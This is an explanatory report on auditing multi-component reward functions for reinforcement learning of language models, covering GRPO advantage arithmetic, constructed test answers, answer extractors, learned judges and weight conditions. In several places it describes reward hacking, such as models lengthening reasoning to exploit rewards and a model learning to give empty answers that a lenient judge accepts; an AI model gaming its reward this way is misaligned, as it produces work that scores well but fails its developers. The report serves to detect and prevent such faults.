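# Checking a Multi-Component Reward Function Before Language-Model Training

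## How several scores become one training signal

A multi-component reward function scores a language model's answer on several criteria, such as correctness, format, length and style, and adds the scores into one number. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm uses only the sum, so if the scores combine badly, the model learns something its developers did not want. Developers can find many of these problems by examining the function before training starts.

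### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning follows. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop: sample the model's answers to a prompt, give each answer a numerical score, adjust the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely, and repeat with the updated model. Each sampled answer is a rollout. For a model that uses tools, a rollout can be a whole episode of tool calls and replies.

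The reward function assigns the score. Training does not require differentiating this function, which would mean calculating how a tiny change in the answer would change the score, so almost any program will work, such as a string comparison, a set of software tests, or a call to another language model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) separates rule-based rewards, which are handwritten checks such as exact answer matching, from learned rewards, which come from a second model trained to predict human preferences or some measure of quality.

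### Why designers add components

A reward function is made up of one or more separate scores or penalties, which this report calls components. The simplest reward function has a single component that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, but designers usually add more.

One reason to include format in the reward is that a checking program has to find the answer before it can judge it. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred family of models, describes mathematics and code rewards that give zero to any response that breaks off early or lacks a single final-answer statement with the prescribed Arabic marker. Other developers make format a separate component worth a fraction of a point.

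Another is that a model may never produce a correct answer to a hard task, which leaves nothing to reward. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce one exact line from a film, with a reward only for the full line. Qwen2-7B, which already had about a 3.5% chance of producing the line, learned it after some 40 steps without progress. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, at about 0.5%, never learned it. Partial credit, which rewards answers that are not fully correct, can teach a model things it almost never produced before. Clay and colleagues based this credit on how few edits separated the answer from the target.

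Length components discourage models from writing more than they need to. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) pairs its correctness rewards for mathematics and code with a length reward that stays at 1 up to a threshold and falls quadratically beyond it. Penalizing length can also lower accuracy. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning had made a model's reasoning much longer, and the researchers suspected that the model was exploiting the reward. They added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and reduced the reward to zero by 16,000. The penalty shortened the reasoning as intended, to a median of about 4,000 tokens, but accuracy on their benchmark fell from 24.6 to 20.91, below the 22.80 the model had scored before any reinforcement learning. The researchers' explanation is that some of the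 tasks needed the long reasoning.

The total reward is the sum of the component scores, each multiplied by a fixed number called its weight. *OmniVChat* (2026), on training models for audio-visual conversation, gives correctness a weight of 1, format 0.5, style 0.5, and efficiency (brevity relative to other replies to the same input) 0.1. Style is harder to check by rule, so designers often use another model to grade it. In *OmniVChat*, the style component returns 1 only if a grading model confirms that the reply meets all seven style criteria.

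Some components only penalise bad behaviour. *Jais 3* subtracts points for repetition, padding and switching between languages, because models can exploit rules. Its repetition penalty is the square of the largest of four statistics (how often the most common word occurs, repeated phrases, duplicated sentences, and how well the text compresses). Each penalty like this adds another term to the sum, which can fail in its own ways.

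### From rewards to an update: GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains the model on how each answer's total reward compares with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a less computationally demanding alternative to an earlier algorithm, PPO. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers, or rollouts, sampled for the same prompt.

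Suppose the model answers a question four times and the reward function returns 1, 0, 0.5 and 1: two correct answers, a wrong one, and one with partial credit. The mean is 0.625. Subtracting it from each reward leaves 0.375, −0.625, −0.125 and 0.375. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean, comes to about 0.41. Dividing by it gives the advantages, about 0.90, −1.51, −0.30 and 0.90. In symbols, for rollout $i$ with total reward $R_i$,

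$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean and $s$ its standard deviation. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantages and lowers it for the others, within limits that keep the model from moving too far in one step.

So the answer with partial credit became less likely, even though its reward was positive. In a group with three answers that score 0, the same answer would have an advantage of 1.73, whether it earned partial or full credit. This is because, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages.

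If every answer in a group gets the same score, the reward produces no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the size of the update for rewards that only mark answers right or wrong. When $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the update is the contrast between the correct and incorrect answers multiplied by the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. With eight answers, that multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single correct answer, and zero when the answers are all correct or all incorrect. For a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect, and so produce no update. Of the two GRPO variants, Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards the groups whose answers all get the same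 score.

When a reward has several components, a component's configured weight is a poor guide to how much it matters on a given prompt. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but three follow the required format, which is worth 0.05. The total rewards differ only slightly, but dividing by their standard deviation enlarges the difference, giving each of the three an advantage of about 1.29 instead of about 0.03. A format weight of 0.5 would also give 1.29. On that prompt, format alone sets the direction of the update. Once every answer in a group has the right format, however, the format component is the same for all of them and cancels out, as *Mental-R1* (2026), a paper on training models for mental health assessment, notes about its own reward.

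### A coding reward with seven components

One published reward function will serve as the example throughout. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to write Python programs that are correct and also fast, using 2,641 programming problems that come with tests and reference solutions. (Their own subject is how correlations between components affect GRPO's division step.) For each problem the model writes eight programs, and each program's total reward is

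$$R = 0.05\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{syntax}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{compile}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{run}} + 0.60\,R_{\text{pass}} + 0.30\,R_{\text{similarity}} + 0.20\,R_{\text{speed}}.$$

| Component | Weight | What earns it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.05 | The response follows the required code format | No other component |
| Syntax | 0.05 | The program is valid Python | No other component |
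| Compilation | 0.05 | The program compiles | Valid syntax |
| Running | 0.25 | The program runs without an error | Compilation |
| Passing | 0.60 | The program passes every test | Running |
| Similarity | 0.30 | The program's structure resembles the reference program's | Code that Python can parse |
| Speed | 0.20 | The program takes less time than the reference | Passing every test |

Each of the first five components gives full credit or none. A program must have valid syntax to compile, compile to run, and run to pass the tests. A program that runs but fails a single test therefore gets partial credit, keeping what it earned for the earlier steps but getting none of the 0.60 for passing. A program with one missing bracket loses six of the seven components and can earn at most the 0.05 for format.

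The speed component is the fraction of the reference program's running time that the new program saves, so a program that takes half as long scores 0.5, which adds 0.10 to the total. A program that is no faster than the reference scores zero. A fast program that fails a test also scores zero, because the component is multiplied by the result of the tests. A factor like this, which withholds one component's reward unless another condition is met, is called a gate.

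Similarity has no such gate. Hu and colleagues compute it by parsing both programs into syntax trees, the nested structures of loops, assignments, calls and so on that Python builds before running anything. They then write out each tree as a sequence of node types and measure how much of the two sequences matches, which gives a score between 0 and 1. The sequences record which kinds of element occur, in what order and at what depth, but not the names of variables and functions or the literal numbers and strings.

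One training problem asks for a function that removes the vowels from a string, and its reference solution contains the string "aeiou". Changing that string to "aeio" makes the program wrong, since it leaves every "u" in place, but the syntax tree keeps exactly the same shape, so the similarity score is a perfect 1. A correct program that builds its result in an ordinary loop, where the reference uses a one-line expression, would score lower on this component. The similarity score rewards resemblance to one particular solution, and a program that resembles it is often, but not always, correct.

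The published code calculates the standard deviation with $n-1$ instead of $n$ in the denominator, which matters to anyone reproducing the numbers. For the four rewards in the earlier example, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.48 and advantages of 0.78, −1.31, −0.26 and 0.78. The advantages keep the same order, and for a fixed group size they all shrink by the same factor.

### When the total rewards the wrong thing

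Designers want the reward to rank answers in a certain order. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes an ideal reward as one that distinguishes fully correct answers from partly correct or incorrect ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define reward misspecification as the training reward's failure to preserve the true objective's ordering. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards answers that score well but serve the true objective badly. Because misspecification is a property of the reward function, a developer can look for it without a trained model, whereas hacking shows up only in a model's behaviour.

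A summed reward can be misspecified even when every component is accurate. *Mental-R1* gives +α for the right format and −α for the wrong one, and +η for the right answer and −η for the wrong one. A correct answer in the wrong format totals η − α, and a wrong answer in the right format totals α − η. The correct answer scores higher only if η is larger than α. Since η varies with the dataset and the class of the answer, this condition has to hold for each combination.

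Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Some gave the right criteria the wrong weights, some used the wrong quantity to measure the right concept, and some measured it over too small an area. Five of the nine led to policies that did badly on the true objective, so a misspecified reward can cause failure but doesn't always. In the video game, where the penalty for jerky movement was too small, the true reward at first rose with the faulty one, then fell with more training. Watching the training curves therefore can't be relied on as a substitute for checking the reward beforehand.

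The checks in this report test for three faults. A component may return values its designers did not expect, such as a zero for a correct answer that the parser failed to read. An incorrect or partly correct answer may receive a higher total than a correct one. Or one component may account for much more of the difference in reward between answers in a group than its designers intended.

Developers can find all of these problems without a training run, which is expensive. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for its larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. For the larger model, sampling the rollouts took 43.8% of the cost, updating the model 43.5%, and grading 12.7%. Each step used about 25,000 rollouts. Checking the reward function requires no updates, only the grader and either a modest sample of rollouts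 or a few answers written by hand. Most developers have far smaller budgets than Xiaomi's, and a wasted run is just as serious a loss for them.

A failed run is also hard to diagnose because, as Pan, Liang and Lin point out, the effect of a reward is mixed up with the choice of algorithm, the training data and the way answers are sampled. To find the cause, a developer usually has to change one thing and train again. *Learning to Learn from Context* used this method to find out what its length penalty did.

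## Testing what each component returns

A fault in one component is hard to see in the total. A style score stuck at 0.5 changes every answer's total by the same amount, and a parser that fails on a trailing full stop can make the model seem bad at mathematics. Developers therefore check components one at a time, before applying the weights. They write down what a component should return, run it on answers whose proper scores they know, and then run it on answers from the starting model (the model before the training run).

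### Writing down the intended values

For each component, the designer needs to know the range, sign and meaning of the value it returns. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value the code can return, and may be much wider than the range in any sample. The sign matters most for penalties, because training rewards bad behaviour if the penalty function returns a positive number for it and the configuration gives that number a positive weight. The meaning is a sentence describing what the number measures, and it should cover the case where there is nothing to measure, such as a table score on a page without tables.

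Listing the values a component can return can expose problems. The answer component in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns 3.0 for an exact match, 1.5 for a match after stray spaces are removed, 0.9 for a number within 10% of the right one, 0.5 for one within 20%, −1.5 for a wrong answer and −2.5 for a missing or unreadable one. A correct answer with a stray space therefore earns half the reward, and a model that can't solve the problem scores higher by guessing any number than by giving no answer. Both effects may be intended, but the designers should be aware of them.

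When a component is a formula, it helps to compare the code's output with a few values worked out by hand. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a model that turns images of document pages into structured text. The length penalty used in training stays at zero until the output exceeds the reference by 30% or by 250 characters, whichever is more, and then rises linearly to 1. With a reference of 1,000 characters, the penalty should be 0 at 1,300 characters, 0.5 at 1,800 and 1 from 2,300 upwards. If the code returns anything else, it has a bug, and the developer can find it without sampling from a model.

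### Constructed answers

A constructed answer is one that a developer writes, by hand or by script, to test what a component returns. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends trying good, bad and near-miss cases before training, because a bug in the reward looks exactly like a failure to learn on the loss curve. For the coding reward with seven components, the vowel-removing problem gives a set like this:

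| Constructed program | Expected scores | What other scores would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: the reference program itself | Passing 1, similarity 1, speed 0 | Broken tests, or timing noise that counts as speed |
| Correct, but written as a loop | Passing 1, similarity below 1 | Tests tied to one way of writing the function |
| Nearly correct: leaves every "u" in place | Passing 0, similarity 1 | Tests in which no string contains a "u" |
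| Well formatted but wrong: returns its input unchanged | Format, syntax, compilation and running 1, passing 0 | Tests that never compare the output |
| Truncated: ends inside an open bracket | Syntax 0 and every later component 0 | An extractor that silently drops broken lines |
| Repeated: the correct function twice | Passing 1, similarity below 1 | A similarity score that ignores extra code |
| Overlong: the correct function and 2,000 lines of comments | The same as without the comments | A length limit that nobody documented |
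| Empty code block | Passing 0, the rest uncertain | Credit for doing nothing |

The score for the empty code block is uncertain. Python accepts an empty file as a valid program that compiles and runs without an error, so from the component descriptions alone, the block could earn the credit for format, syntax, compilation and running, a total of 0.40. It would earn less if the running component also calls the missing function, because that call would raise an error. Running the reward function on an empty block takes seconds and shows which score it gets.

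The overlong and repeated programs can pass every test, and none of the seven components directly penalises length or repetition. That may be fine for short Python functions, but the designers should make that choice deliberately.

Test answers for format components should include some with the correct format but no content. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero unless the output begins with exactly one non-empty block of reasoning. After measuring a defect in its reasoning data or outputs, the team extended the check to reject blocks containing only a placeholder, such as "none", "null" or "no reasoning". Testing with an empty block would not have caught these, since a block containing "none" isn't empty.

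If a component uses a language model as a judge, the constructed answers should include some with no content. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, reports that some judges approve a response consisting of a single colon. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of responses that contained only a single symbol or a generic opening phrase, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Newer judges may do better than these older models, but larger judges weren't reliably safer in the surveyed studies. In one experiment that trained a model on mathematics problems with a yes-or-no judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers.

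### OCRia-1's tests and the rules they led to

OCRia-1's reward has 34 components. Twelve are penalties that return zero unless the output has a specific fault. Rangapur and colleagues tested every component on constructed answers before training, and the faults they found in the components led them to three rules for writing one.

A component with nothing to compare must return zero. When components returned a fixed middle score instead, an empty answer received a quarter of the maximum total. With equal weights, this happens if half of the components return 0.5 and the rest return zero. For a table component, a middle score does harm when the page has a table and some rollouts leave it out, because those rollouts still get credit. If the page has no table, the choice between zero and a middle score makes little difference to training, because every rollout gets the same score from that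 component and it cancels out.

A component that checks reading order must also check that the output contains text. OCRia-1 scores reading order by finding pieces of the reference text in the output and measuring how many are in the right order. An empty output has nothing out of order, so a check on order alone would give it a good score.

A check on counts or labels must require correct placement, because otherwise an answer can score well with every element in the wrong place. The chart component, for example, counts a number only if it sits under the same row and column headers as in the reference, so a model that copies all of a chart's numbers into a list earns no reward from this component.

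Constructed answers can also reveal a penalty that gives the worse of two bad answers the higher reward. Rangapur and colleagues decided against a penalty for short outputs because it can reward an empty output more than one containing half the page. They don't explain how, but this could happen if the penalty is zero for an empty output, because there is nothing to compare, and larger than the content score for half a page. They instead use a gate, which multiplies the content scores by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.3 as the output gets shorter. With a 5,000-character reference, a 2,500-character output keeps about 91% of its content score, while an empty output still scores zero for content.

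If the penalty for unfinished tables applied only to those missing a closing tag, a model could score higher by omitting a table than by cutting one short. The penalty therefore also covers tables with far fewer rows than required. To find faults like this, a developer has to compare the scores of two bad answers, since each score may look reasonable by itself.

### Finding the answer in the text

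A correctness component extracts the final answer from the text before comparing it with the reference, so an extraction error makes the score wrong even if the comparison works correctly.

A small open testbed from 2026 measured this for three extractors, using 500 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to grade-school mathematics problems. The prompt told Qwen to put its final answer between answer tags. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had agreed with hand-written labels in 48 of 50 cases, identified the final answer Qwen actually gave in each response. By its labels, 140 answers were correct and 360 were wrong. F1 combines the two kinds of error into one score, where 1 is perfect.

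| Extractor | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number in the text | 12 of 140 | 5 of 360 | 0.938 |
| Lenient: the right number anywhere, including the working | 5 of 140 | 57 of 360 | 0.813 |
| Strict: only a number between the answer tags | 96 of 140 | 2 of 360 | 0.473 |

The strict extractor did badly because this model used the tags in fewer than half of its answers. When a model was trained on the same testbed with the strict extractor as its reward, its score rose from 0.100 to 0.270 and its use of the tags from 0.417 to 0.890. Much of the apparent improvement in mathematics may therefore have come from using the tags more often.

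Verma, by contrast, advises against taking the last number as the answer. In one of Verma's evaluations, the model's reasoning used up the 512-token limit before it reached the final answer, so a fallback rule took a number from the middle of the working and a good model appeared to fail. After Verma raised the limit, turned off the model's reasoning mode and used a strict extractor, the trained model scored 90.5% and the untrained one 89.5%. Verma recommends reading the answer only from a marked box and returning no answer if the box is missing.

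The two results are compatible. The last number in a reply is often the answer if the model finishes, but rarely if the reply is cut off. A strict extractor is safe if the model reliably marks its answers, but otherwise it partly measures format. The developer therefore has to read some of the starting model's answers before choosing an extractor. The same applies to designs that mix the two methods. *PreFT* (2026) reads the first number after a marker, but if the marker is missing, it takes the last number in the text, which is likely to be wrong when the answer is cut off.

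An extractor that makes fewer errors doesn't guarantee better training. In the same testbed, the model trained with the last-number extractor got 32% of 50 test questions right, compared with 46% for the untrained model. This is weak evidence for any broader claim, because it comes from one training run and a difference of seven questions, and the extractors ranked differently when test answers were sampled another way.

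### Comparing the answer with the reference

To test the comparison, a developer can start by giving the component the reference answer, which should get full marks but often doesn't. Scripts can then produce many more cases. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) applied 43 changes to 4,990 reference answers. Some changes keep the meaning, such as adding a full stop, and others alter it, such as adding one to a number. The change determines the right verdict, so nobody has to judge the results.

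The four mathematics checkers that Xin tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers rewritten without changing their meaning. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in one of them, the default configuration of the Math-Verify library. These faults are easy to repair once found. The percentages are not error rates for training, because models don't produce all of these variants equally often. For real answers, Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct.

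One of Xin's checkers also accepted wrong answers, in a pattern that an average would hide. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer otherwise. Tests using only small numbers would have missed this. If the code contains a tolerance or threshold, the constructed answers should include values on both sides of it.

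The reference can be wrong too. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) describes a reward for extracting facts from military press releases. Each answer's score is the fraction of its fields that match the reference. One constructed answer names the province "paktia", but the reference has "paktya", a spelling that occurs in 197 of the dataset's 4,822 items. The answer is correct, but it scores 0.8 because one of its five fields doesn't match. The paper's solution is a list of known aliases, which the component applies to both the answer and the reference before comparing them.

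### Scores that stand for an error

A component also needs a rule for what to return when its own code fails. The component in *PreFT* that runs Python programs returns 0.0 for syntax errors, exceptions, timeouts and wrong output. That is a reasonable reward, but a developer can't tell from the number alone whether the program was wrong or the test server was overloaded.

Defaulting to full marks causes more confusion. In Open R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the accuracy component returned 1.0 for every answer if it couldn't parse the reference, in order to skip the problem. In *Fail to parse gold solution*, Lynnzake (2025) reported a training run that kept printing the parsing error. In *Solution for Potential Inflation of Reward Metrics for Unparseable Go…*, agulati18 pointed out that the default inflates the reported reward. The identical scores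 cancel out within the group, as intended, but the update on that problem then depends only on any other components, such as format or length.

*Fix accuracy reward for math* (lewtun, 2025), the project's correction, changed the score for failed parsing and made the parser handle plain references such as "6". According to Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, the accuracy component in its TRL training library now returns no value when parsing fails, so training skips the example.

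Each component should record a status along with its score, such as "judged", "no answer found", "timed out" or "reference unreadable", so that errors aren't mistaken for rejections of correct answers. In Xin's audit, one checker accepted 87.3% of the equivalent rewrites and crashed on or failed to parse the rest. It was right about every rewrite it managed to judge, so stricter or looser matching wouldn't have helped. Verma's logs have separate fields for parsing errors, truncation and the version of the reward code.

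### Reading the distribution on the starting model

Constructed answers cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so the next step is to sample answers from the starting model, in groups as in training, and plot each component's values. The developer should also check the spread within groups, since a component can vary widely between prompts and still be constant in every group. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the GRPO trainer logs the reward from each function and the average standard deviation within groups.

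A constant value is normal for a penalty when the model doesn't have the fault, and for a format score when the model has already mastered the format, but it can also mean that the component is broken. Scoring a constructed answer that should change the value distinguishes these cases. For example, if an obviously repetitive text leaves the repetition penalty at zero, the penalty doesn't work. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for diffusion-model training, treats a persistently high share of groups with no spread, for example above half, as a sign that the reward has saturated or that the tasks are badly matched to the model.

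A distribution of nearly all zeros may mean only that the task is hard. In one of Verma's runs, a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics had a reward of exactly zero in about 70% of steps. Verma nearly stopped the run, but the mean reward in the remaining steps was 0.48, and the model was learning from them. In another run, on a number puzzle, the length limit had cut off every answer. The plots look alike, so the developer should check how many answers were complete, then whether the extractor found anything in them, before concluding that the model can't do the task.

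If many answers get the maximum score, either the model is already good at what the component measures or the component is too easy to satisfy. For example, a format check might accept "none" as reasoning, or an accuracy score might default to 1.0. Reading twenty of the top-scoring answers usually shows which explanation is correct.

A component that gives full credit or none should produce two clusters of scores, but two clusters from a component that should give graded scores suggest that something other than quality is splitting the answers. In the coding example, the similarity score could separate one-line solutions from loops, with correct programs in both clusters. One of the clusters may also be a default value. If many answers score exactly 0.5 or exactly −2.5, those scores are more likely to come from one branch of the code than from similar quality.

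Rare extreme values can do disproportionate damage because they enlarge the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the other four score 0. The correct answers have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If an unbounded penalty then lowers one wrong answer's score to −10, the mean falls to −0.75 and the standard deviation rises to about 3.53. The correct answers' advantage drops to 0.50, while that of the other three wrong answers rises to 0.21, so training makes those three more likely. Ratios with a small denominator are a common source of extreme values. OCRia-1's length penalty avoids them by dividing by at least 250 characters and capping the result at 1.

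### Testing whether a learned score fits its name

If a component is itself a trained model, a developer can't tell from the code what its scores mean, and can learn their range only by running it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined two reward models, which gave scores from −6.9 to 7.1 and from −8.5 to 6.2. A developer can also test whether a score measures what its name describes, such as "helpfulness".

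ArmoRM is an open reward model with 19 separate outputs, or heads, with names such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. An audit measured how often each head gave the higher score to the reply people had preferred in a pair. Guessing would give 50%, and the threshold for passing was 65%. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies, only the readability head passed. The safety head reached 52.0% and the helpfulness head 42.9%. On RewardBench, whose pairs mostly isolate one ability, 17 of the 19 heads passed, and safety reached 85.1%.

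The difference comes largely from the test. In ordinary preference data, the better reply may be safer, clearer and shorter at once, so a head that measures only one of these qualities can't predict the choice. People may also prefer the less wordy reply, in which case a perfect verbosity head would score below 50%. Pairs that differ mainly in one quality are a much better test. On such pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the verbosity head scored 95%, up from 39%. On pairs that differed in helpfulness, the helpfulness head scored only 67%, while the safety head scored 71%. The helpfulness score does respond to helpfulness, but so do the scores from other heads, and a designer who adds several of these heads as separate components may be counting much the same thing repeatedly.

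Regression gives a broader picture of what a learned score rewards. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two were qualities that the reward model should reward, harmlessness and helpfulness, and 17 were features that it might have picked up by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_{\tau}\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon,$$

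where $r(t)$ is the score of text $t$, $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever is specific to the prompt, $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_{\tau}$, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the others stay the same.

Training a reward model on these preferences raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Both changes were in the intended direction, but an eloquent text still gained more than a third as much as a harmless one. In 26% of pairs, the trained model also gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected. Among the pairs where the model disagreed with the human choice both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo chose the same reply as the human only 34% of the time, which suggests that many of the human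 labels were doubtful.

These coefficients are associations and depend on the labels from GPT-4 Turbo. To test for a cause, a developer can rewrite a reply so that only its style changes and score it again. Revel and colleagues did this and found that a more positive tone often increased the reward model's disagreement with people. Looking inside the reward model is a less reliable shortcut. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) can split a score into contributions from the model's internal parts, but on two production reward models, the size of a part's contribution didn't predict how much the score depended on that part.

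## Separating correct answers from partial and wrong ones

Even if every component returns the right value, the total can rank answers in the wrong order. To check for this, a developer calculates the gap:

$$\text{gap} = \min_{\text{correct } y} R(y) \;-\; \max_{\text{other } y} R(y),$$

where $R(y)$ is the total reward of answer $y$. The gap is the lowest total of any correct answer minus the highest total of any answer that is wrong or only partly correct. If it is positive, every correct answer outscores every other answer. A negative gap is an overlap, which means that some incorrect or partly correct answer can outscore some correct one.

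GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the gap has to be positive within each prompt but need not be positive across all prompts. A positive gap across all prompts guarantees a positive gap within each one and is often easier to calculate. The designers also have to decide what counts as correct. In the coding reward, a correct program is one that passes every test, so a faulty program counts as correct if the tests are too weak to catch the fault.

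### A condition on the weights

For a weighted sum, the configuration alone gives a lower bound on the gap. Let $C$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, with weight $w_C$. Let the other components $R_k$ have positive weights $w_k$ and ranges from $a_k$ to $b_k$. In the worst case, a correct answer gets the lowest value of every other component, for a total of $w_C + \sum_k w_k a_k$, while an incorrect answer gets the highest, for a total of $\sum_k w_k b_k$. Subtracting gives

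$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; w_C - \sum_k w_k\,(b_k - a_k).$$

The gap is therefore positive whenever the correctness weight exceeds the sum, over all other components, of the absolute value of each component's weight times the width of its range.

Only the width of each component's range matters, because adding a constant to a component changes the scores of correct and incorrect answers equally. In the mental health reward described earlier, correctness runs from −η to +η, so its width of 2η replaces $w_C$. The format component has a width of 2α, so the condition is again η > α. The reward in *OmniVChat* narrowly fails the test if each component runs from 0 to 1, because correctness has a weight of 1 and the other weights add up to 1.1.

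Partial credit narrows the reward gap between a correct answer and a partly correct one. In one of their experiments, Clay and colleagues give 1.0 for the correct answer to a mathematics problem, 117, and 0.6 for 118, which a model reaches if it does the calculus correctly but overlooks one detail. The gap of 0.4 is smaller than the 0.5 penalty for a response that doesn't end with a boxed answer. A response that boxes 117 and then adds a closing remark could therefore score 0.5, less than a response that ends with 118 in a box. This depends on how strictly the code interprets "end with", which can be checked by scoring a response constructed for the purpose.

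The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes that the worst values of all the components can occur together, and often they can't.

### The gap in the coding reward

The coding reward appears to fail. Passing has a weight of 0.60, and the other six components, each with a range of width 1, have weights that add up to 0.90, so the bound is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30. This calculation treats the components as independent. It compares a correct program that earns only the 0.60 for passing with an incorrect one that earns full marks for everything else, including speed.

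Neither program can exist under the dependencies that Hu and colleagues built in, because passing depends on the earlier steps and speed depends on passing. The attainable totals are these:

| Program | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 0 | 0.05 |
| Valid syntax, but does not compile | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Compiles, but stops with an error | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Runs, but fails at least one test | 0.35 | 0.70 |
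| Passes every test | 0.95 | 1.50 |

A passing program always receives 0.05 for syntax, 0.05 for compilation, 0.25 for running and 0.60 for passing, for a total of at least 0.95. A failing program can receive at most 0.40 for format, syntax, compilation and running, plus 0.30 for similarity, for a total of 0.70. A passing program therefore scores at least 0.25 more than a failing one. If the grader can read only programs in the required format, every passing program also receives the 0.05 for format, and the minimum difference is 0.30.

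A failing program can earn the full 0.70 available to it. The faulty vowel-removing program, which has "aeio" in place of "aeiou", does so because it runs and has a similarity of 1. Its score is still well below the reference program's 1.30.

The similarity weight is what a designer would most easily set too high. If that weight is $w$, the "aeio" program scores 0.40 + $w$. A correct program with similarity $s$, no credit for format and no speed advantage scores 0.95 + $ws$. The wrong program is ahead if

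$$w\,(1 - s) > 0.55.$$

For a correct program that barely resembles the reference, overlap therefore becomes possible when the weight rises above 0.55. For a correct loop with a similarity of 0.5, the limit is 1.10. If format is required, the limits rise to 0.60 and 1.20.

The gate on speed also widens the gap. Without it, a program that did nothing and finished almost instantly could earn nearly 0.20 for speed, raising the highest failing total to about 0.90 and cutting the gap to 0.05. The developer should run a few test programs through the full reward function to confirm that the code enforces these dependencies, because the positive gap depends on them.

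The scores in the lower rows of the table overlap. A program that crashes but resembles the reference can score 0.45, while one that runs without resembling it can score as little as 0.35. The gap between correct and incorrect answers doesn't measure how incorrect answers rank against each other, but that ranking matters mainly on prompts where the model has no correct answer to learn from. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* finds that partial credit can help or hurt learning.

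### Rewards that are not plain sums

Multipliers, branches and thresholds can break the ordering of correct, partial and wrong answers even if the weights look safe. *CantoneseLLM v2* adds half the task score to half the mean of several auxiliary scores, then multiplies the sum by a factor between 0 and 1 for using the right language and script. For mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong task score and auxiliary scores that span 0 to 1, a correct answer with no auxiliary credit and a wrong answer with full auxiliary credit both earn 0.5 before the multiplication. The language factor can then push the correct answer below the wrong one. The team wants answers in the wrong language to lose reward, so this is a fault only if such an answer still counts as correct.

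The reward formula in *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains models to propose scientific ideas, conflicts more clearly with its aim. A judge marks each idea on nine yes-or-no criteria, five primary (such as feasibility and grounding in the literature) and four secondary. The paper calls the reward lexicographic, meaning that secondary criteria should matter only after primary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all criteria it meets. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria therefore scores 7, while one that meets all five primary criteria scores 5.

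An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore scores 5, regardless of how many secondary criteria it meets, while an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria scores 7. An idea that meets four of each scores 4, and would gain three points by failing one more primary criterion. There are only 30 combinations of primary and secondary counts, so a short script can list every possible reward and find this reversal. Whether the reversal affected training depends on how often the model produced such ideas.

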